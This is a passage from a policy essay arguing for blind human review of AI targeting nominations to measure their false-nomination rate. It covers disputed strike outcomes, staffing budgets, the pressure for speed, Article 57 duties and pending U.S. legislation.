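Even a complete list of civilian deaths would not give the software's false-nomination rate. A strike on a genuine ammunition store can kill the family next door, and a strike on an empty barn wrongly labelled as a store may kill nobody.

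### Disputed outcomes

A case in Shabibi's article shows how hard it can be to establish an outcome. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

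If testers accept the military's account, software found a target that people had overlooked, but if they accept Barakat's, the detection led to the deaths of two civilians. In both accounts there was a vehicle, so the detection itself was correct. The dispute is over what the people in it were doing, and it is unclear whether the software played any part in judging that.

Official findings on civilian deaths can also change. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that US Africa Command claimed to have killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017, while Amnesty International alleged that five of the strikes had killed 14. In April 2019, after a year of denials, the command admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed civilians, according to Airwars (2018). The Pentagon also accepted that two strikes in Yemen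 in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). A tester who scored these strikes from the official record a few months after they happened might have recorded no civilian deaths.

These problems support premise 3. When outcomes do show whether a targeting decision was right, as they did after the Kabul strike, that evidence is extremely valuable, because investigators on the ground can find even a mistake that people and software both made.

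The best use of such investigations might be to test the reviewers. A force could choose some past strikes at random, find out as much as possible about each site, and give blind reviewers the files as they stood before the strike. Their answers would show how often they accept valid and invalid targets, the two rates required for the correction. The sample would omit targets that were never struck, so the force would need other cases whose validity is known to represent them.

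This would require investigators and good records, but Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database.

### Questions that no later fact can settle

Better investigations would help only with questions of fact, such as whether a long vehicle under netting is a missile launcher. Such questions have a true answer even if nobody ever learns it. But the law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates, and no later discovery can establish how much harm is excessive.

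Suppose a commander expects a strike on a launcher to kill two civilians and judges that acceptable, but a bus turns into the road and ten people die. The deaths may show that the estimate was careless, or only that the commander was unlucky. They do not show whether it would have been acceptable to kill two civilians to destroy the launcher. An outcome with no deaths would not show that the decision was right either.

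A reserve should therefore ask reviewers to answer the factual parts separately:

- Is the vehicle a launcher?
- How many people are likely to be within the blast area?
- How long would it take the enemy to replace it?

Testers can compare these answers with later evidence, where it exists, and can apply the correction for reviewer error to the yes-or-no question. The correction doesn't work for proportionality because it estimates a true share, and there is no true share of proportionate strikes independent of anyone's judgment.

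Blind human decisions on proportionality are still useful as a record of how officers apply the rule. If 18 of 20 officers would refuse a strike that the software ranks near the top of its list, the commander should know that the ranking departs from the force's practice. This 90% disagreement should not be treated as an error rate, because the officers may share a bias. If they all undervalued civilian lives, they would tend to agree with software that had the same fault, and the force would be falsely reassured.

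Whether a man was a combatant depends both on what he did and on the standard that officials apply. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in which the US military counted a dead person as a terrorist, although it had apparently not found the person to be associated with al Shabaab, the Somali armed group. The coordinator of a reserve would have to write the standard down before the review, because otherwise two reviewers could agree on every fact and still give opposite answers.

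### Agreement is not accuracy

Because the truth is hard to establish, a force may be tempted to measure how often its software agrees with people instead. In December 2023, the Guardian reported that a statement on the Israeli military's website described the goal for Gospel, a system that recommends targets to analysts, as a complete match between its recommendations and a person's identifications.

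It would be a mistake for developers to aim for software that matches analysts completely. Suppose analysts judge 90% of buildings correctly. Software that always matched them would make the same errors. Software that judged 97% correctly would have to disagree with the analysts on at least 7% of buildings, so a developer aiming for a complete match would reject the better system.

High agreement can also arise by chance, as it can in breast screening. A person and a program that each accepted 90% of files at random would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

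The Israeli goal might instead be a rule for individual targets, under which a site goes forward only if the software and an analyst both identify it. That rule is easier to defend, because if each accepts 20% of invalid sites and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. It would also exclude more valid targets, since if each accepts 90% of them, both will accept only 81%. The protection would be weaker if the analyst saw the recommendation first or relied on the same outdated record as the software.

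## What a reserve costs, and the pressure for speed

An analyst who spends the morning judging files blind has less time to prepare that night's strikes. Premise 5 of the argument for a reserve is that a force can spare the staff and time. Whether it can depends on how many cases it reviews and, above all, on whether strikes have to wait for the reviewers.

### The pace of recent operations

NATO struggled to strike 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, according to *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025). The campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was far faster. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours.

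Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 340 strikes a day, so the figure of 1,000 probably describes the opening day rather than the whole campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or 500 a day, in a sworn declaration. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirms that the declaration is authentic.

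Targeting staffs can be very small. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 did the work of 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people received 1,000 nominations in a day and did nothing else for an eight-hour shift, each nomination would get just under ten minutes of one person's time. An unnamed European general quoted by Tollast and colleagues wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would leave about three minutes for each.

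### The case for speed

People who want faster targeting argue that delay also gets people killed. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, says that NATO designed its targeting for small wars, and that a war against an equally capable state would require hundreds of strikes a day. Forces would have to respond to some targets, such as artillery and missile launchers, faster than people can decide on a response. If approval takes an hour, a battery can fire on friendly troops, drive away and fire again. An air-defence radar may transmit only briefly, and a force that doesn't locate it in time may lose an aircraft.

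Analysts are also scarce. Hart points out that NATO's targeting specialists need formal training and accreditation, so the alliance could not quickly find hundreds more in a crisis. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the military often left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts. A force with too few analysts also makes mistakes, such as missing a launcher because nobody watched the footage.

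Some practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that they doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards. They argued that NATO's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules, and that a force that slows down to follow those rules takes an unacceptable risk. Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons, adopted the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards slow a process down because they add steps to it.

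The case for speed is strongest for weapons that are about to fire and weakest for buildings that will still be there next week. Hart now advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing the article recommends. That is a reason for caution about the proposed remedy, but the shortage of specialists is still real.

Speed also helps less if the targets are wrong. Tollast and colleagues warn that false radio and radar signals could lead a force to waste ammunition, and they note that the fast campaigns in Gaza and Iran had not yet produced a strategic victory. If a force strikes 340 targets a day and 10% of them are invalid, it wastes 34 strikes a day. So even a commander who cares only about winning, and not about the people who might be in the buildings hit, has a reason to want to know the software's error rate.

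### An illustrative staffing budget

No force has published the cost of a reserve, so the figures below are invented, apart from the pace of 1,000 nominations a day. Suppose the force picks 30 of the 1,000 at random for blind double review and each reviewer spends 45 minutes on a file. The daily work is

30 files × 2 reviewers × 0.75 hours = 45 hours

If each review takes 1.5 hours of analyst time, reviewing 30 nominations a day would take about six analysts working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing all 1,000 of the day's nominations would take 1,500 hours, or about 188 analysts. After ten days, the smaller team would have judged 300 cases, enough for a rough estimate of the false-nomination rate.

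A faster pace greatly increases the number of analysts needed to review every target but hardly changes the number needed for a fixed daily sample. At the European general's 3,000 targets a day, full review would take about 563 analysts, while a daily sample of 30 would still take six.

Six is a minimum, however, because it covers only the reviewing. To hide which files came from the software, the coordinator has to mix in others, and somebody has to rebuild each file from the original sources if the software chose the evidence. If the coordinator adds one other file for each machine nomination, and rebuilding takes two hours a file, the budget looks like this:

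| Daily task | Hours | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews of each of 30 machine nominations | 45 | 5.6 |
| Two reviews of each of 30 other files | 45 | 5.6 |
| Arbitration of five disagreements, at 45 minutes each | 4 | 0.5 |
| Rebuilding 60 files | 120 | 15 |
| **Total** | **214** | **26.7** |

Covering seven days a week with analysts who each work five would raise the number needed from 27 to about 38. More than half the work goes into rebuilding files, so that is the best place to save labor. A simple search could do much of the rebuilding by collecting, without ranking, everything recorded within a set distance of the building over the past month. Reviewers would then have more to read, and 45 minutes might no longer be enough.

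A reserve of 27 analysts would outnumber a 20-person targeting cell, and a commander might reasonably object to having more people checking the software than using it. But if the software really does the work of 1,980 people, the reserve would use up less than 2% of the staff saved. Finding the analysts is a harder problem, because many of those 1,980 people will have moved to other jobs or left, and some will have lost the skills that a blind reviewer needs.

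The force can also choose how soon it wants an answer. Judging 300 machine nominations twice takes 450 hours, not counting the other files or the preparation. Two analysts could do this in 60 working days by spending about half of each day on it. To get the answer on the first day of a war, the force would need 57 analysts.

The other two forms of reserve need different resources. A cell that searches for targets with the software off needs drones and satellites as well as people. Tollast and colleagues expect sensors to be in high demand in a major war, so the cell's requests would compete with those of units in combat. The resources a red cell needs depend mainly on how many cases it builds, and it can reuse them after each software update, at least until developers learn them.

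### Reviewing before a strike or afterwards

The budget covers staff, but not the effects of delaying strikes. If every strike had to pass blind double review, a force with only six analysts could clear 32 cases a day, which would slow it to roughly NATO's pace in Libya.

A review after the strike requires staff but takes none of the commander's time. But it comes too late to save the people in the building under review.

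Holding strikes for review prevents only a small share of wrongful strikes if the sample is random. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 daily nominations are not valid targets. A random sample of 30 will contain about three of them. Perfect reviewers will stop those three but delay 27 valid strikes, and the review will not affect the other 97 invalid nominations. Three wrongful strikes a day matter a great deal, but a random sample is a poor way to prevent them. A force that wants to prevent wrongful strikes should choose the riskiest nominations for extra review, such as those against buildings in crowded towns, and keep the random sample for measurement.

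The sample is useful mainly because the force can act on the result. Suppose 40 of the 100 bad nominations each day come from one fault, such as mistaking bakery depots for ammunition stores. If reviewers expose the fault after ten days and developers repair it, there will be 40 fewer bad nominations a day from then on. Investigators can also use rejections to decide which bombed sites to examine first, and may find civilian deaths that the force would otherwise never have recorded.

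Ten days is still a long time in a short war. At their average pace, US forces in Iran would have struck about 3,400 targets in the first ten days, and probably more, since the opening was the most intense part. The best time for the review is therefore before the war starts, when nobody is waiting for it to finish. Tollast and colleagues attribute the scale of the first strikes on Iran to decades of collected data, and report that Israel "banks" targets ahead of a conflict. If a bank held 10,000 fixed sites and the files needed no rebuilding, ten analysts could give each site two blind reviews in about 188 working days.

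A peacetime review would have to use fresh images, because the danger with banked targets is that their records may be old, like the one for the school in Minab. Some entries would go out of date again before a war began, so the force would still need to check each site shortly before striking it. The review would also provide little evidence of how the software performs against an enemy that has started to move and hide.

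### From planned strikes to missile defence

Different kinds of attack leave very different amounts of time for a review:

| Attack | Time available | Blind review before firing | Blind review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a fixed site | Days or weeks | Possible for every case, given enough staff | Possible |
| Strike on a target found during operations | Minutes to a day | Possible only if the target is likely to stay put | Possible |
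| Missile defence | Seconds or minutes | Impossible | Possible, from recorded data |

The US military allows 72 hours to plan a day's air missions, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Two analysts working at the same time could judge a file in 45 minutes, and an arbiter would need another 45, so a review could fit into that time if the analysts were free. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI offers a chance to revisit the 72-hour timeline and make air power more responsive. A 90-minute review would fit even if planners cut the timeline to 12 hours, but files could spend much less time waiting in a queue.

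In missile defence, the threat is already in the air, and a crew that paused for a second opinion could be killed while waiting. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators turn that function on.

A reserve could still test such a system later. Reviewers would see the radar record up to the moment of firing, without the system's classification, and judge whether the object was a missile or an aircraft. They might have a better reference standard than reviewers of bombed buildings, because a friendly air force knows where its own aircraft were. In 2003, Patriot crews helped to shoot down two friendly aircraft, which shows that automatic classification can fail when crews have the least time to question it.

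Hart proposes a "command rheostat", a setting that would tighten human control over strategic targets and loosen it for urgent tactical ones. A force could vary its reserve in the same way, conducting blind reviews before planned strikes on sensitive sites and after all other strikes. But if urgent targets are exempt from prior review, staff who are short of time will be tempted to label more targets urgent, so the force would need to monitor how targets are categorized.

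### Whether the law could require a reserve

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which binds all states.

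A commander's duties depend largely on what is "feasible". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, cites a related treaty that defines the word as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander with two minutes and one analyst therefore has fewer duties in practice than one with two weeks and 50 analysts.

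Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't justify skipping precautions by citing time pressure it created itself, including by choosing an AI system that shortens the time for checking. This is persuasive when the force controls the timetable, such as when it plans to hit a long-known barracks on a particular morning, but less so when the enemy sets the pace, such as when a launcher is preparing to fire on a city. Many cases fall in between. For example, a force may have a real military reason to strike hundreds of fixed sites in the first hours of a war, because the enemy will move equipment out of them once the war begins.

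Shoker and Dorsey add that technology can raise the legal standard. If it makes further precautions feasible, the law may expect a well-equipped force to take them. By that argument, a force whose software saves the work of nearly 2,000 people can hardly claim that it has no analysts to spare for checking. A government could answer that what is feasible depends on what else those analysts might do, such as finding the battery that is shelling its troops. It might also object that the rule would penalise the more advanced side. But the duty protects civilians, who are owed no less protection because the other side has worse equipment.

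Even on this reading, the law would support some kinds of blind review better than others. The duty to verify applies to the target a force is about to attack, so a review of past strikes does not satisfy it. Blind review before a planned strike could count as verification, although a current photograph might do more good for less effort.

The better legal argument for a reserve that works after strikes is indirect. Human Rights Watch maintains that attackers can't meet their duties unless they can foresee, with enough confidence, how a system will perform. A force that doesn't know its software's error rate has trouble showing that it can foresee this. A reserve is one way to measure that rate, but other forms of testing might also satisfy the law. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Shoker and Dorsey argue that the law requires blind human decisions, and Article 57 sets a duty without prescribing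 a method. The law seems more likely to require adequate evidence about the software than to require a reserve.

A reserve could also increase a commander's legal exposure. If a review found that half the nominations of mobile launchers were wrong, a commander who went on approving them without extra checks would find it hard to claim that nobody knew. The exposure should make commanders more careful, but it also gives them a reason not to commission a review.

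### Proposals in Congress

A bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, comes closer to requiring a reserve than current policy does. Members of both parties introduced it in July. For five years after it became law, commanders or operators would have to verify each target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The bill would exempt missile defence.

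Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes this as a non-AI source, but the bill's wording is looser and would allow material that AI had only partly produced. The bill would also allow an officer to read the software's recommendation before looking for something to confirm it. At Minab, the error was an old database entry written by people, which would apparently have met the requirement.

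The Pentagon would also have to report within a year how far the new rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. That could provide the first public evidence of how much time extra checking takes. But the bill doesn't require the Pentagon to report how many mistakes the checks caught, so Congress might learn about the delays without being able to weigh them against the benefits. Requiring a blind sample as well would provide the missing evidence.

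Congress's work on the annual defence bill could also help. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A coordinator would need such records to reconstruct what information the software had. The draft would also set up a store of data on failures and near misses, and have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would call for guidelines on AI that supports target development or recommends engagements. Those guidelines would cover decision-support systems, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out.

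*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. If the witnesses are right, adding another approval may achieve little. A reserve could show how many of the machine's mistakes the existing approvals let through, though it would not put people back in control.

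### Fewer people to do the checking

Before these proposals reached Congress, the Pentagon had already cut many of the staff who might do extra checks. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to the Pentagon's annual report, which Shoker and Dorsey cite. Even the smallest version of the reserve, with six analysts, would take two-thirds of the remaining staff. Liang reports that the Pentagon also proposed cutting its operational test office's budget by two-thirds, although the Senate committee's draft would make that office responsible for testing whether AI systems work under realistic conditions.

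These cuts suggest that the military's leaders give this work a low priority, rather than that the military is unable to staff a reserve. An organisation that can run a campaign of 13,000 strikes can find six analysts, or 38, if its leaders want to. The cuts also make it harder to find reviewers who do not report to the commander whose strikes they are judging.

The Pentagon might reply that software can do more of the checking. It reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to confirm information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, an hour's work would take less than two minutes, and the time saved could easily be enough to staff a reserve. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Civilian-protection software can also make mistakes, so someone would need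 to test it, too, against people working without it.

### Why supporters of a moratorium might object

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, want states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet several conditions. The systems would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and avoid unreliable or improperly gathered data. The speed and scale of operations would have to stay within what users can mentally handle, and life-and-death decisions would have to remain deliberate and informed.

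Supporters of this position may think a reserve would make the practice look respectable. A government could point to its team of blind reviewers whenever anyone criticised a strike, while the software went on nominating 1,000 targets a day. They have good reason to worry. The Israeli army reportedly relied more on its Lavender system after a random check of it, although even by the army's own estimate one nomination in ten was wrong.

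Human Rights Watch also rejects using a system on real people to learn how it behaves, instead of establishing this beforehand. A reserve used only to review past strikes is open to that criticism, because it may first reveal a problem after a bakery has been bombed. The reserve should therefore supplement testing before deployment.

Some campaigners want tighter rules without a moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a letter to Congress in June 2026 asking that a human operator approve every target, with enough time and information for genuine judgment. If that meant 45 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations, it would take about 94 analysts a day, even with only one on each case. The group is therefore partly asking for fewer strikes, which its supporters may welcome.

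A reserve and a moratorium are compatible in principle. During a moratorium, a force could let the software produce nominations that only the coordinator saw, and compare them with what analysts decided without it. The Scottish screening study likewise hid its AI's opinions until the routine decision was final. The comparison would provide evidence on whether the software was reliable, but not on whether it was explainable or whether its data was gathered lawfully. Some supporters of a moratorium would still reject such a trial because it is preparation for using the software.

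A force that already uses such software could decide before the review begins what false-nomination rate would make it stop using the software for a given type of target, and publish that limit. This is only a partial safeguard, but without it a commander under pressure could call almost any result good enough.
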